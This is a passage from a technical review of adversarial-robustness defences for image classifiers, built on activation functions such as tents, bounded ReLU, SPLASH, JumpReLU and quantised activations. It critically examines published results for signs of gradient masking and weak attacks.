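δ starts at 1, and all the channels of a layer share one δ, so a network with six tent layers has only six extra parameters. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, δ stays between 0.05 and 1. The lower limit stops tents from closing altogether, and the upper limit stops them from growing until they no longer constrain anything.

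The last ingredient is weight decay on δ, a penalty that pulls it towards zero. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η and decay strength λ, each update would be

δ ← δ − η·(∂L/∂δ + λδ).

The tent narrows until the extra loss from narrowing it further balances λδ. Rozsa and Boult use Adam, an optimiser that rescales the steps of each parameter, but λδ still acts to narrow the tent. They call this narrowing "squeezing the tents", and it matters more to their results than the tent shape does.

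### Why narrow tents silence neurons

If a pre-activation follows a standard normal distribution, as it roughly does after batch normalisation, a tent is active for inputs whose pre-activation falls between −δ and δ. These make up 68% of inputs at the starting width of δ = 1, 38% at δ = 0.5 and 4% at the lower limit of 0.05. A ReLU with the same pre-activation distribution is active for 50% of inputs.

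In the best MNIST network, the top layer had the widest tents, with δ = 0.2337, and the next widest had δ = 0.1279. By the same calculation, these tents are active for about 18% and 10% of inputs, and those in the other four layers for a smaller share.

These percentages are only a rough guide, because batch normalisation usually ends by multiplying its output by a learned scale γ. A tent of half-width δ applied to γz equals γ times a tent of half-width δ/γ applied to z. A network can therefore halve both δ and γ and keep the same share of neurons active, and the next normalisation layer largely cancels the smaller output. This means a small δ suggests that most neurons are inactive but does not prove it. On CIFAR-10, Rozsa and Boult applied weight decay only to δ, so nothing stopped γ from shrinking with it.

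Inactive neurons make gradient-based attacks harder. A gradient reaches the pixels only along paths on which every neuron is active. If half the neurons in each of six layers are active, independently, then one path in 64 carries a gradient. If a tenth are active, one path in a million does. A neuron whose input is just outside the tent's nonzero range contributes nothing to the gradient, although a small change in that input would activate it.

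The toy network shows what can go wrong. Give it tents of half-width 0.5 and change its output to

g = 0.1 − f(4x₁) − 3·f(x₂).

For the image (0.3, 0.6), the pre-activations are 1.2 and 0.6. Both lie outside the tents, so g = 0.1 and the classification is "cat". The gradient is exactly zero, so neither FGSM nor PGD started from the original image changes it. But lowering x₂ by 0.15 brings the second neuron into its tent with an output of 0.05, and g drops to 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05, which is "dog". PGD with one random start within this budget of 0.15 finds the adversarial example about one time in six, when x₂ starts below 0.5.

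Narrow tents also shorten the distance over which a gradient remains valid. The slope reverses at z = 0 and drops to zero at ±δ, so an attack step that moves a pre-activation by more than δ reaches a region where the old gradient no longer applies. A model with narrow tents may therefore score well under attack either because the tents limit the damage that small changes do, or only because they prevent the attack from finding the changes that would fool the model.

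### The MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments

For MNIST, Rozsa and Boult used a small network called MNIST-Net, with four convolutional layers (which apply the same small filters across the whole image) and two fully connected layers of 200 neurons each. They replaced all six ReLU layers with batch normalisation and tents, and trained for 40 epochs, or passes through the training data. As controls, they gave two ReLU networks standard training, one with the added batch normalisation and one without. They also trained a network with batch normalisation adversarially, following Mądry and colleagues' MNIST recipe but with a PGD step of 0.1, ten times the size of theirs.

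The CIFAR-10 experiments used two 28-layer wide residual networks, whose shortcut connections carry signals past groups of layers. WRN-28-1 has the standard width and WRN-28-10 is ten times as wide. The budget was 0.032, or 8.16/255, and adversarial training used the usual 7 PGD steps. This comparison is less clean than the one on MNIST because the training settings differed as well as the activation function. The ReLU networks used stochastic gradient descent and weight decay on the weights, while the tent networks used Adam and decay on δ only. No ReLU control used the tent networks' optimiser and decay settings.

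The six attacks were FGSM, the basic iterative method (BIM), PGD, DeepFool, and the l2 and l∞ versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack. BIM starts from the original image and repeats FGSM in smaller steps. Rozsa and Boult took the attacks from an open-source library and used its default settings, except for the budget and step size on CIFAR-10, which they adjusted. BIM, PGD and DeepFool ran for up to 100 iterations.

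The table gives accuracy in per cent on the 10,000 test images of each dataset. The number after "tents" is the strength of the weight decay on δ, and the last column is the average over the six attacks.

| Network | No attack | FGSM | BIM | PGD | C-W l∞ | DeepFool | C-W l2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Net, ReLU | 99.50 | 11.82 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 40.00 | 7.49 | 5.82 | 11.0 |
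| MNIST-Net, adversarial training | 99.36 | 96.13 | 91.46 | 91.46 | 94.58 | 2.09 | 85.17 | 76.8 |
| MNIST-Net, tents (0.12) | 99.20 | 87.56 | 88.38 | 88.37 | 97.77 | 92.92 | 95.81 | 91.8 |
| WRN-28-1, ReLU | 93.05 | 17.92 | 4.39 | 4.39 | 4.59 | 40.05 | 4.53 | 12.6 |
| WRN-28-1, adversarial training | 73.26 | 59.09 | 53.38 | 53.38 | 55.80 | 17.26 | 13.91 | 42.1 |
| WRN-28-1, tents (0.03) | 81.26 | 78.39 | 75.04 | 75.04 | 79.67 | 80.88 | 46.68 | 72.6 |
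| WRN-28-10, ReLU | 95.58 | 42.37 | 2.98 | 2.98 | 4.11 | 25.52 | 3.58 | 13.6 |
| WRN-28-10, adversarial training | 86.72 | 64.95 | 51.56 | 51.56 | 54.91 | 9.78 | 17.91 | 41.8 |
| WRN-28-10, tents (0.004) | 85.27 | 83.62 | 84.70 | 84.63 | 81.23 | 83.41 | 23.65 | 73.5 |

In Rozsa and Boult's main comparisons, tents gave higher accuracy under attack than adversarial training, 91.8% against 76.8% on MNIST and 73.5% against 41.8% for the wide network on CIFAR-10. However, tents reduced accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The wide tent network was about ten points less accurate than its standard-trained counterpart and slightly less accurate than the adversarially trained one. In the narrow network, tents preserved more accuracy than adversarial training, 81.3% against 73.3%.

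Narrowing the tents with weight decay accounts for most of the measured gain. On MNIST, tents without weight decay kept only 2.39% accuracy under PGD, and tents with a decay of 0.01 kept 1.97%. Every one of these tents has a half-width of at most 1, so its open-space risk is already bounded in the sense of Rozsa and Boult's second theorem, but that was not enough to stop PGD. Rozsa and Boult can answer that a narrower tent reduces the risk further, and accuracy under PGD does rise to 75.20% at a decay of 0.10 and 88.37% at 0.12. But it falls to 67.59% at 0.14, and accuracy under FGSM falls from 87.56% at 0.12 to 64.05% at 0.14. The headline MNIST figure comes from the best of five settings, judged by results under the same attacks, and this way of choosing can favour a network on which the attacks happen to fail.

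### What the averages combine

FGSM, BIM, PGD and the l∞ version of Carlini-Wagner have a perturbation budget. The other two attacks, DeepFool and the l2 version of Carlini-Wagner, are minimum-norm attacks, so high accuracy under either mostly indicates that the attack failed.

The tent network's lead on MNIST comes entirely from DeepFool, which left it with 92.92% accuracy and the adversarially trained network with 2.09%. Over the other five attacks, adversarial training averages 91.8% and tents average 91.6%. Over the four attacks with a budget, adversarial training leads by 93.4% to 90.5%.

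Rozsa and Boult took DeepFool's success as a weakness of adversarial training and wrote that adversarial training made the network less robust than the standard-trained one. That conclusion requires knowing the size of the changes, because a network that DeepFool fools on 98% of images with large changes is more robust than one that it fools on 93% with tiny changes. Rozsa and Boult did not report average sizes, but they showed sample images and noted that the Carlini-Wagner l2 attack made some quite visible changes against the tent network on CIFAR-10. This is weak evidence in the tents' favour, but an attack with too few steps can also make larger changes than necessary.

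On CIFAR-10, the tent networks still lead when counting only attacks with a perturbation budget, by 83.5% to 55.7% among the wide networks. But the minimum-norm results give reason to doubt that these attacks worked. Carlini-Wagner l2 cut the wide tent network's accuracy to 23.65%, while DeepFool left it at 83.41%. So for at least 59.76% of the test images, Carlini-Wagner found an adversarial example and DeepFool found none, even though it could make a change of any size.

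Some of these attacks were also weak against networks without tents. DeepFool left the undefended WRN-28-1 with 40.05% accuracy. The Carlini-Wagner l∞ attack left the undefended MNIST network with 40.00%, while PGD with the same budget left 0.39%. The default settings of the attack library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, are a likely cause. In its current documentation, *art.attacks.evasion*, the Carlini-Wagner l2 attack tries 10 values of the constant c, with 10 iterations for each. Carlini and Wagner's comparison allowed about 2,000 times as many steps, although each step in the library also includes a short search for a good step length. DeepFool's documented default overshoots the boundary by a factor of one millionth instead of the original 2%, so rounding could leave an image correctly classified. Rozsa and Boult used an older version, 0.10.0, whose defaults may have differed.

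The average also counts one attack twice. BIM and PGD give identical accuracies for most networks and never differ by more than 0.08 points. PGD without a random start is practically the same attack as BIM, and according to the current documentation, PGD starts from the original image by default. The toy example showed how much a random start can matter for tents.

Averaging accuracy across attacks is wrong because an attacker needs only one attack to work. AutoAttack counts an input as robust only if every attack on it fails, so by that rule robust accuracy cannot exceed the lowest accuracy under any single attack with a budget. Among the white-box attacks, that limit on MNIST is 87.56% for tents and 91.46% for adversarial training.

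### Signs of gradient masking

Rozsa and Boult also ran transfer attacks, using adversarial examples made on the standard-trained ReLU networks. These should be weaker than white-box attacks. The next table compares accuracy, in per cent, under the two kinds of attack. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Network | FGSM, white-box | FGSM, transferred | PGD, white-box | PGD, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
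| MNIST-Net, tents (0) | 68.13 | 70.23 | 2.39 | 72.25 |
| MNIST-Net, tents (0.10) | 80.34 | 70.94 | 75.20 | 79.95 |
| MNIST-Net, tents (0.12) | 87.56 | 73.90 | 88.37 | 83.88 |
| MNIST-Net, adversarial training | 96.13 | 97.86 | 91.46 | 98.57 |
| WRN-28-10, tents (0.001) | 74.84 | 74.15 | 23.06 | 80.76 |
| WRN-28-10, tents (0.002) | 77.22 | 73.26 | 54.73 | 80.72 |
| WRN-28-10, tents (0.003) | 84.58 | 82.66 | 83.27 | 84.52 |
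| WRN-28-10, tents (0.004) | 83.62 | 82.48 | 84.63 | 83.86 |
| WRN-28-10, adversarial training | 64.95 | 85.03 | 51.56 | 85.86 |

White-box attacks reduced the accuracy of every adversarially trained network more than transferred attacks did, as is normal. The best MNIST tent network shows the reverse. One FGSM step computed on another network left it with 73.90% accuracy, while up to 100 PGD steps computed on the tent network itself left 88.37%. The white-box attacks therefore missed adversarial examples within the same budget of 0.3 for at least 14% of the test images. The tent network's robust accuracy on MNIST can't be higher than 73.90%, well below the 88.50% that AutoAttack left for Mądry and colleagues' network.

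White-box FGSM caused slightly more errors than white-box PGD on the best MNIST tent network, which is a second sign of masking. FGSM also caused more errors at a decay of 0.14, by 3.5 points.

The gain from squeezing under white-box FGSM also looks mostly like a failure of the attack. As the decay increased from 0 to 0.12, accuracy under white-box FGSM rose by 19.4 points, from 68.13% to 87.56%. Accuracy under transferred FGSM started at almost the same level but rose by only 3.7 points. Transferred examples do not depend on the tent network's gradients, so if squeezing had mainly made the network more stable, both accuracies should have risen by similar amounts. Accuracy under transferred PGD rose by 11.6 points, however, so squeezing may have had some real effect as well.

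The evidence of masking is weaker on CIFAR-10. In the headline network, transferred PGD was stronger than white-box PGD by 0.77 points (77 of 10,000 images), and FGSM was stronger than PGD by 1.0 point. With a decay of 0.003, white-box PGD was stronger than both transferred PGD and FGSM, as is normal. Transferred FGSM beat white-box FGSM in seven of the eight CIFAR-10 tent networks, usually by one or two points. This is weaker evidence than the PGD result, because FGSM can be inaccurate on a curved network even without masking in the usual sense.

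White-box PGD had strikingly little effect, even though it used the network's weights. It reduced the number of images the headline network classified correctly from 8,527 to 8,463, adding only 64 errors, while transferred PGD added 141.

Other researchers interpret such reversals in the same way. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) diagnoses gradient masking in two defences, CAAA and SODEF, because black-box attacks on them succeeded more often than white-box AutoAttack. High accuracy under FGSM also does not show that tents make a network robust. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, accuracy under FGSM rises with accuracy under AutoAttack across defences that do not mask gradients, but networks that mask them do not follow this pattern.

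This evidence shows that the published white-box accuracies for tent networks are too high on MNIST and probably too high on CIFAR-10. It doesn't show by how much, so tent networks may still have some robustness. On CIFAR-10, the lowest accuracy under an attack with a perturbation budget is 81.23%, for Carlini-Wagner l∞, and the true figure could be anywhere from zero to that. The transfer attacks don't establish a minimum either, because a network can withstand most adversarial examples made on other networks and still be vulnerable to many made on itself. The adversarially trained WRN-28-10, for example, kept 85.86% accuracy under transferred PGD but only 51.56% under white-box PGD.

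Rozsa and Boult could easily have checked further for gradient masking by raising the attack budget, but they reported only one budget per dataset. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) takes two results as evidence that a defence does not mask its gradients: strong attacks with large budgets reduce its accuracy to zero, and its loss under FGSM rises linearly with the budget. If PGD with a budget of 0.5 had still failed on many CIFAR-10 images, masking would have been certain, because an attacker with that budget can turn every image grey.

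### A failed replication and a smoother tent

Alemany, Worthington and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Robust Activation Functions for Reduced Adversarial Vulnerability*, tested the tent activation function in LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They could not match Rozsa and Boult's published performance. They also could not match the published performance of SPLASH, a learned piecewise-linear activation function.

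This is a weak negative result. Alemany and colleagues do not give the accuracy they obtained with tents, or say whether the shortfall was in ordinary accuracy, robustness or both. They used a different network and a fixed learning rate of 0.01, and do not mention batch normalisation before the tents or weight decay on δ. Rozsa and Boult's networks failed under PGD without enough weight decay, so omitting it could explain the difference. At the least, adding tents to a network does not guarantee the published results.

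The two groups also disagree about how much computation it takes to train a network with tents. Rozsa and Boult wrote that it takes no more than regular training. Alemany and colleagues wrote in one place that tents and SPLASH lengthen training by up to a factor of two, and in another by a factor of two to three, but gave no timings for tents. Both groups could be right if a single pass takes about the same computation but a tent network needs more passes to reach a given accuracy. Even if tents tripled the computation, they would still require much less than adversarial training, which takes about eight times as much as standard training on CIFAR-10.

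Alemany and colleagues thought the tent's sharp corners were a weakness. When they plotted the decision surfaces of two-layer networks on artificial data, the one with tents had steep steps. Their own proposal is a smooth bump based on the generalised gamma distribution:

f(x) = |c|·u^(cα − 1)·exp(−u^c) / (s·Γ(α)), where u = (x − μ)/β,

for u ≥ 0, and 0 for u < 0. Here Γ is the gamma function, α and c control the shape, s the height, β the width and μ the position. They set α = 1, c = 3, s = 1.17, β = 3 and μ = −2.6, which simplifies the formula to

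f(x) = 3u²·exp(−u³)/1.17, where u = (x + 2.6)/3.

The resulting function is bell-shaped and peaks at about 1.00 near x = 0.02. It falls to 0.63 at x = −1 and 0.66 at x = 1, and to 0.10 at x = −2 and 0.16 at x = 2. Its width stays fixed during training, unlike the tent's.

Alemany and colleagues wanted to combine five properties that earlier work had linked to robustness: differentiability, symmetry, a response confined to a finite range, smoothness and low curvature. Their function meets some of these only approximately. The bell is slightly lopsided, and its response is exactly zero only below −2.6. For positive x, the response is about 0.013 at x = 3 and shrinks quickly but never reaches zero. They report a maximum curvature of 1.44, against 1.27 for swish (a smooth relative of ReLU) and 1.91 for tanh. But differentiating the formulas twice gives maxima of about 0.88 for the new function,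 0.50 for swish with its slope parameter at 1, and 0.77 for tanh, so by that measure the new function has the highest curvature of the three.

They tested it with FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner l2 from the same attack library, changing only the budget. For each network, they attacked 1,000 random test images that it had classified correctly. On MNIST, FGSM with a budget of 0.1 succeeded on 23% of images with the generalised gamma function, compared with an average of about 51% with ReLU, swish and tanh. They report similar advantages under the other two attacks and on CIFAR-10, although the generalised gamma function's results under Carlini-Wagner varied more from run to run than those of the other functions. At a CIFAR-10 budget of 0.06, they report a 26.3% improvement over the published SPLASH results. Training took about 25% longer than with ReLU.

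These experiments have the same weakness as Rozsa and Boult's. The strongest numerical comparison uses a one-step attack with a third of the usual MNIST perturbation size, and they include no transfer or gradient-free attacks, which could reveal gradient masking. Alemany and colleagues required their function to be differentiable to avoid masking. This rules out jumps and corners, but a differentiable function can still be almost flat. Theirs has a slope of about −0.04 at x = 3, so neurons with large pre-activations pass on very little gradient, much like neurons whose inputs fall outside a tent.

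They also combined the new function with adversarial training on MNIST. It remained more robust to PGD than the other activation functions, and they put the overall gain in robustness at about 33% on average over perturbation budgets up to 0.3. Rozsa and Boult never combined tents with adversarial training.

### The missing tests

Nobody appears to have published a test of tents against AutoAttack or an attack designed for them. Later comparisons of activation functions tend to leave tents out. For example, *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven functions under adversarial training, none of them tents.

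Such an attack could use the real tents in the forward pass and the derivative of wider tents in the backward pass, so that neurons just outside the active range pass on a gradient again. Athalye and colleagues broke several defences with this kind of substitution. In the toy example, a backward pass with tents of half-width 1 gives the second neuron a slope of −1 at x₂ = 0.6, where the ordinary gradient was zero. One FGSM step with a budget of 0.15 then lowers x₂ to 0.45 and changes the answer to "dog".

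The other weakness of the original tests is that the MNIST attacks moved each pixel by a third of the perturbation budget at every step, which can carry a pre-activation right across a narrow tent. Smaller steps and several random starts would address this.

Rozsa and Boult's MNIST tent network without weight decay is also a promising source for transfer attacks. It has the same layers and activation function as the headline network, but PGD fools it on almost 98% of images. Adversarial examples made on a ReLU network already reduced the headline network's accuracy to 73.90%, and examples made on this tent network might transfer better.

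## Saturating, bounded and thresholded activation functions

The tent is one of several activation functions designed to limit what a neuron passes to the next layer. Others flatten for large inputs, cut off small ones, or round the output to a few levels. Their designers usually reported large gains in robustness. Stronger attacks removed nearly all of the gain in saturating networks and bounded ReLU, and the published results for most of the other designs contain signs that the original attacks were too weak.

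### Linearity and radial basis functions

These designs go back to the claim by Goodfellow and colleagues that networks are too linear to resist attack. They thought this was true even of networks with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which flattens near 0 and 1. People tune such networks to keep most neurons in the steep, almost linear middle of the curve, which makes training easier.

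For contrast, they tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, in which each unit responds most strongly at a centre and less with distance from it. On MNIST, FGSM with a budget of 0.25 made an RBF network without hidden layers misclassify 55.4% of the images. Its average confidence in these errors was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. A linear softmax classifier misclassified 99.9%, with an average confidence of 79.3%.

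Goodfellow and colleagues called RBF networks "naturally immune" because they have low confidence when they misclassify adversarial examples. This helps only if the system rejects low-confidence predictions. Without rejection, the network's robust accuracy was at most 44.6%. FGSM is also a weak test of rejection because it is not designed to make the network confident in a wrong class. OpenMax similarly rejected many adversarial examples until the attacker aimed for the middle of another class.

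RBF units also generalise poorly, because each responds only near one point. Goodfellow and colleagues tried deep RBF networks and other models with quadratic units, but every model that resisted attack had high training error. Later designers therefore kept ordinary weighted sums and limited only the activation function.

### Saturating networks

Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, took the idea from neuroscience. The branches of a biological neuron often act like switches, so the neuron adds up only some tens or hundreds of inputs linearly. An attacker who relies on many small changes adding up would have little to work with. To imitate this, they kept the usual sigmoid and ReLU functions but added a penalty to the training loss that pushes neurons onto the flat parts of these functions:

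λ · Σ φ_c(h), summed over all neurons in all layers,

where h is a neuron's pre-activation and φ_c(h) is its distance from the nearest point at which the activation function is flat. ReLU is flat below zero, so its penalty is max(0, h). The sigmoid is never completely flat, so they used its slope, σ(h)(1 − σ(h)), which is 0.25 at h = 0 and 0.007 at h = 5. They raised λ gradually from zero during training.

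The table gives their MNIST results in per cent, first without an attack and then under FGSM with a budget of 0.25. The adversarial training used FGSM, not PGD.

| Network | Standard training | Adversarial training | Saturation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, sigmoid | 97.6 / 0 | 92.27 / 81.71 | 97.01 / 94.43 |
| Fully connected, ReLU | 98.1 / 0.41 | 92.29 / 91.04 | 95.24 / 94.59 |
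| Convolutional, ReLU | 99.35 / 5.62 | 99.32 / 83.83 | 99.33 / 98.45 |

The saturated networks also withstood iterative attacks with no limit on the size of the change. For some pairs of digits, such as turning a 3 into a 7, the attack failed even after 30 million steps. L-BFGS, an optimisation method that also estimates curvature, failed on most pairs within 1,000 iterations. An attack without a size limit should always succeed, so these failures are a sign of gradient masking, although Nayebi and Ganguli took them as evidence of robustness.

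They explained the robustness by the shape of the function the networks had learned. Along a straight line from one digit to another, the output of a saturated network hardly changed for long stretches and then switched abruptly. They expected gradient attacks to struggle on such a flat surface. This is plausible, but a boundary that is hard to find could still be close to the input.

In *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, Brendel and Bethge (2017) trained their own saturated networks and examined the gradients. In the sigmoid network, over 98% of the gradient entries were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, the whole gradient was zero, so FGSM did not change the image.

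To remedy this, they made the sigmoids less steep while computing the gradient, then applied the resulting perturbation to the original network. Accuracy under FGSM fell from 96.6% to 1.7%. In the ReLU network the final softmax was saturated, so they scaled down its inputs instead, and accuracy fell from 98.0% to 8.4%.

#### A gradient that rounds to zero

For example, suppose a final sigmoid neuron turns the toy network's output, g = 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 2, into a probability of "cat", σ(k·g), where k is the gain, or steepness. The answer is "cat" when the probability exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when g is positive. The decision boundary therefore does not depend on k, and the image (0.3, 0.6), where g = 1, is 0.2 away from it at every gain.

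With k = 1, the probability is 0.73 and its gradient with respect to the pixels is (0.79, 0.59). With k = 20, the probability is 0.999999998 and the gradient is about (0.00000016, 0.00000012). This gradient is tiny, but FGSM uses only the signs of its components. However, single precision keeps only about seven digits, so the probability rounds to exactly 1. The computed slope σ(1 − σ) is then 1 × 0 = 0, and FGSM leaves the image unchanged.

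An attacker can get around this by computing the gradient with k = 1. Both entries of this gradient are positive, so FGSM with a budget of 0.15 lowers both pixels and produces (0.15, 0.45), where g = −0.05. The original network, with k = 20, gives this image a 27% probability of being a cat and classifies it as a dog.

#### What remains of the defence

Nayebi and Ganguli also proposed a mechanism that does not depend on vanishing gradients. Saturated networks had many weights near zero and a few very large ones. In a linear classifier, an l∞ attacker can shift the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A hundred weights of 0.1 and a single weight of 1 both have a Euclidean length of 1, but their sums are 10 and 1, so concentrating the weights makes the attack ten times weaker. Nayebi and Ganguli calculated that for linear classifiers with random weights, drawing the weights from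 a saturated network's distribution could increase the change an attacker needs to make, relative to the brightness of the image, by as much as 300%.

This effect may be real, but it was not enough to protect the whole network. The weights in Brendel and Bethge's copies had a similar distribution, and the stabilised attack still succeeded on nearly every image. Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code, so they could not rule out that the original networks differed from theirs. They also did not test the convolutional network, which had the highest reported accuracy.

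The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites the results of Nayebi and Ganguli, along with similar work on associative memories, as support for the linearity hypothesis, and also mentions the reply to Nayebi and Ganguli. But if the attacks failed because of rounding, the saturated networks provide little evidence about linearity.

Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the same numerical problem made the gradients unstable in a later defence, which combined several classifiers that each ended in a sigmoid. The attack's loss then took a logarithm of the combined result. They concluded that the defence masked its gradients, because its accuracy did not reach zero even at a budget of 0.5. The defence's designers had cited its rapid loss of accuracy at larger budgets as evidence against gradient masking.

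### Bounded ReLU

Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, put a ceiling on ReLU:

f(z) = min(max(z, 0), t).

They set t = 1 and also trained the network on images with random Gaussian noise, which takes far less computation than adversarial training. The ceiling was meant to stop small disturbances from building up from layer to layer. They pointed out that each output of a bounded layer can change by at most t, whatever the weights, but this bound offers little protection because it does not shrink when the attacker's change shrinks. For example, softmax probabilities can never change by more than 1 in any network, and a successful attack changes them by nearly that much.

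In a white-box FGSM test on MNIST with a budget of 0.1, the ceiling raised a plain convolutional network's accuracy from 73.88% to 87.74%. In a network with a shortcut connection, it lowered accuracy from 61.88% to 58.51%. Zantedeschi and colleagues also ran DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, but their accuracy tables for these attacks use examples transferred from another network.

In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) rebuilt the defence from its description and attacked it directly with their l2 attack. The attack succeeded on every image without modification. The table gives the average l2 size of the changes required to each image.

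| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 2.04 | 0.56 |
| Bounded ReLU | 2.14 | 0.58 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.66 | 0.66 |
| Both | 2.58 | 0.67 |

Bounded ReLU on its own increased the change needed to fool the network by about 5% on MNIST and 4% on CIFAR-10. Combining it with the noise gave almost no more robustness than the noise alone.

### Symmetric activation functions and SPLASH

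Three years before the tent, Zhao and Griffin (2016), in *Suppressing the Unusual*, applied the RBF idea to single neurons. Instead of measuring the distance between a whole image and a centre, they passed each pre-activation through a bump centred on zero. One version was exp(−z²). The other was

mReLU(z) = min(ReLU(1 − z), ReLU(1 + z)),

which is exactly a tent with a fixed half-width of 1. They observed that pre-activations on ordinary images cluster around a central value, and reasoned that a bump would suppress unusual ones.

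Their best networks combined mReLU with training on noisy images. The attack was a single gradient-sign step towards a wrong class. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.03, slightly below the usual 8/255, the best network had 61.2% accuracy, compared with 11.5% for a plain network without the extra noise training. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, the figures were 92.7% and 6.6%.

On MNIST, with a larger budget of 0.5, the mReLU network still classified 53.7% of the attacked images correctly. Turning every image grey, which that budget allows, would have cut accuracy to about 11%, so the attack missed adversarial examples for more than 40% of the images. Zhao and Griffin argued that small gradients force the attacker to make large changes, but this holds only if the gradients stay small all the way to the decision boundary. They did not try an iterative or adaptive attack, so it is unknown how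 much robustness would remain under one. Networks with Rozsa and Boult's similar tent activations failed under PGD when trained without weight decay on the tent width.

SPLASH lets the network learn the shape of the function. Tavakoli, Agostinelli and Baldi (2020), in *SPLASH*, built it from ReLUs facing both ways:

h(z) = Σ a₊ˢ·max(0, z − bˢ) + Σ a₋ˢ·max(0, −z − bˢ).

The bends are at 0, ±1, ±2 and ±2.5, and each layer learns eight coefficients a that determine the slopes between them. The function starts out as ReLU and becomes roughly symmetric during training. Tavakoli and colleagues, citing Zhao and Griffin, suggested that this symmetry might explain its robustness. The analogy is weak because SPLASH is always zero at z = 0 and learns positive outputs on both sides, whereas a tent peaks at zero. The formula also doesn't require SPLASH to fall off for large inputs.

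Two of the attacks on SPLASH used no gradients, so their results are harder to attribute to gradient masking. One changes a few pixels by trial and error, and the other, the boundary attack, starts from a misclassified image and moves it closer to the original. With LeNet-5 on CIFAR-10, changing one pixel fooled the ReLU network on 736 of 1,000 images and the SPLASH network on 514. The boundary attack fooled them on 801 and 619 images respectively. SPLASH therefore seems to offer some protection against weak attacks, although the pixel attack ran for at most 40 iterations.

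The advantage was smaller under stronger gradient attacks. Under FGSM, SPLASH reduced successful attacks on the same network from 690 to 493 at a budget of 0.02, but only from 825 to 772 at 0.06. Under Carlini-Wagner l2, the number fell from 932 to 898. Even that attack was too weak, because it had no limit on perturbation size and still failed on 68 to 106 of 1,000 images in undefended ReLU networks across four architectures. The white-box tests did not include PGD or an attack adapted to SPLASH, and Alemany and colleagues could not reproduce SPLASH's published performance.

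### JumpReLU

Tents and bounded ReLU limit large signals, whereas JumpReLU removes small ones. Erichson, Yao and Mahoney (2019), in *JumpReLU*, defined it as

J(z) = z if z > κ, and 0 otherwise.

The main advantage of a thresholded ReLU is that it needs no training. The user substitutes it for ReLU in a finished network and chooses the threshold κ by checking how much ordinary accuracy the network loses. Small changes that keep a pre-activation below the threshold don't affect the output, but a small change across the threshold has a larger effect than it would with ReLU. With κ = 0.4, lowering a pre-activation from 0.41 to 0.39 lowers the output from 0.41 to 0, whereas with ReLU the output would fall by only 0.02.

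Erichson and colleagues ran white-box PGD, DeepFool and a trust-region attack, which they describe as about as strong as Carlini-Wagner but faster. The table shows their results for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with κ = 0.07. The last two columns give the average size of the change needed to fool the network, as a percentage of the image's size. The DeepFool column is for the l∞ version of the attack.

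| Training | Activation | No attack | PGD accuracy | DeepFool change | Trust-region change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ReLU | 94.31 | 0.37 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Standard | JumpReLU | 92.58 | 0.95 | 14.3 | 1.9 |
| Adversarial (FGSM) | ReLU | 93.72 | 60.43 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| Adversarial (FGSM) | JumpReLU | 93.01 | 67.89 | 44.4 | 6.1 |

After JumpReLU replaced ReLU, DeepFool needed input changes ten times as large, but the trust-region attack needed changes only about one and a half times as large. DeepFool relies on a linear approximation that does not account for the jump, so its result mostly reflects a failure of the attack. With standard training, the JumpReLU network had practically no accuracy under PGD. Adversarial examples made on the original ReLU network were slightly more effective, leaving 0.39% accuracy.

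The 7.5-point gain on the adversarially trained network is more interesting, but PGD ran for only seven steps. Erichson and colleagues found that PGD needs more steps to fool networks with JumpReLU, so part of the gain may disappear under a longer attack. A suitable adaptive attack would replace the jump with a smooth slope in the backward pass.

### Quantised activation functions

Rakin, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Defend Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples*, rounded each activation to a few levels, a technique that engineers otherwise use to make networks smaller. Their fixed version passes the pre-activation through tanh, rescales the result to a value y′ between 0 and 1, and rounds it:

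f(y′) = 2·round((2ⁿ − 1)·y′)/(2ⁿ − 1) − 1.

With n = 2 bits, the possible outputs are −1, −0.33, 0.33 and 1, and with one bit they are −1 and 1. A small disturbance disappears if the value stays within the same interval, but it can switch a one-bit neuron from −1 to 1 if the value is close to a threshold. The function is a staircase, so its true gradient is zero almost everywhere, like that of the toy network with rounded outputs.

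In a second version, the network learns the thresholds during adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, one-bit activations of this kind raised accuracy under white-box PGD from 48.70% to 77.62%. Several other results suggest that the gradients were masked:

- FGSM left 76.09%, so one step did more damage than PGD.
- Adversarial examples made on a separate network, VGG16, left only 49.18%.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack never succeeded, although it has no size limit.
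- A black-box attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs also had no success, because small test changes disappear in the rounding. It fooled the network with ordinary ReLUs 81.75% of the time.

If the transfer attack used the same budget as PGD, the one-bit network's robust accuracy was at most 49.18%, almost the same as ReLU's accuracy under white-box PGD. The transfer attack was probably not very strong, because VGG16 itself kept 44.94% accuracy under it. Rakin and colleagues took the black-box results as further support for their defence and did not try a smooth backward pass.

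They also tested fixed quantisation without adversarial training. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on every image, but the average l2 change it made rose from 0.12 with ordinary activations to 0.55 with one-bit activations. This is the best evidence that rounding helps on its own, but misleading gradients can also cause an attack to find larger changes than necessary. An attack with a smooth backward pass would show how much of the increase reflects real robustness.

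### A data-dependent output activation

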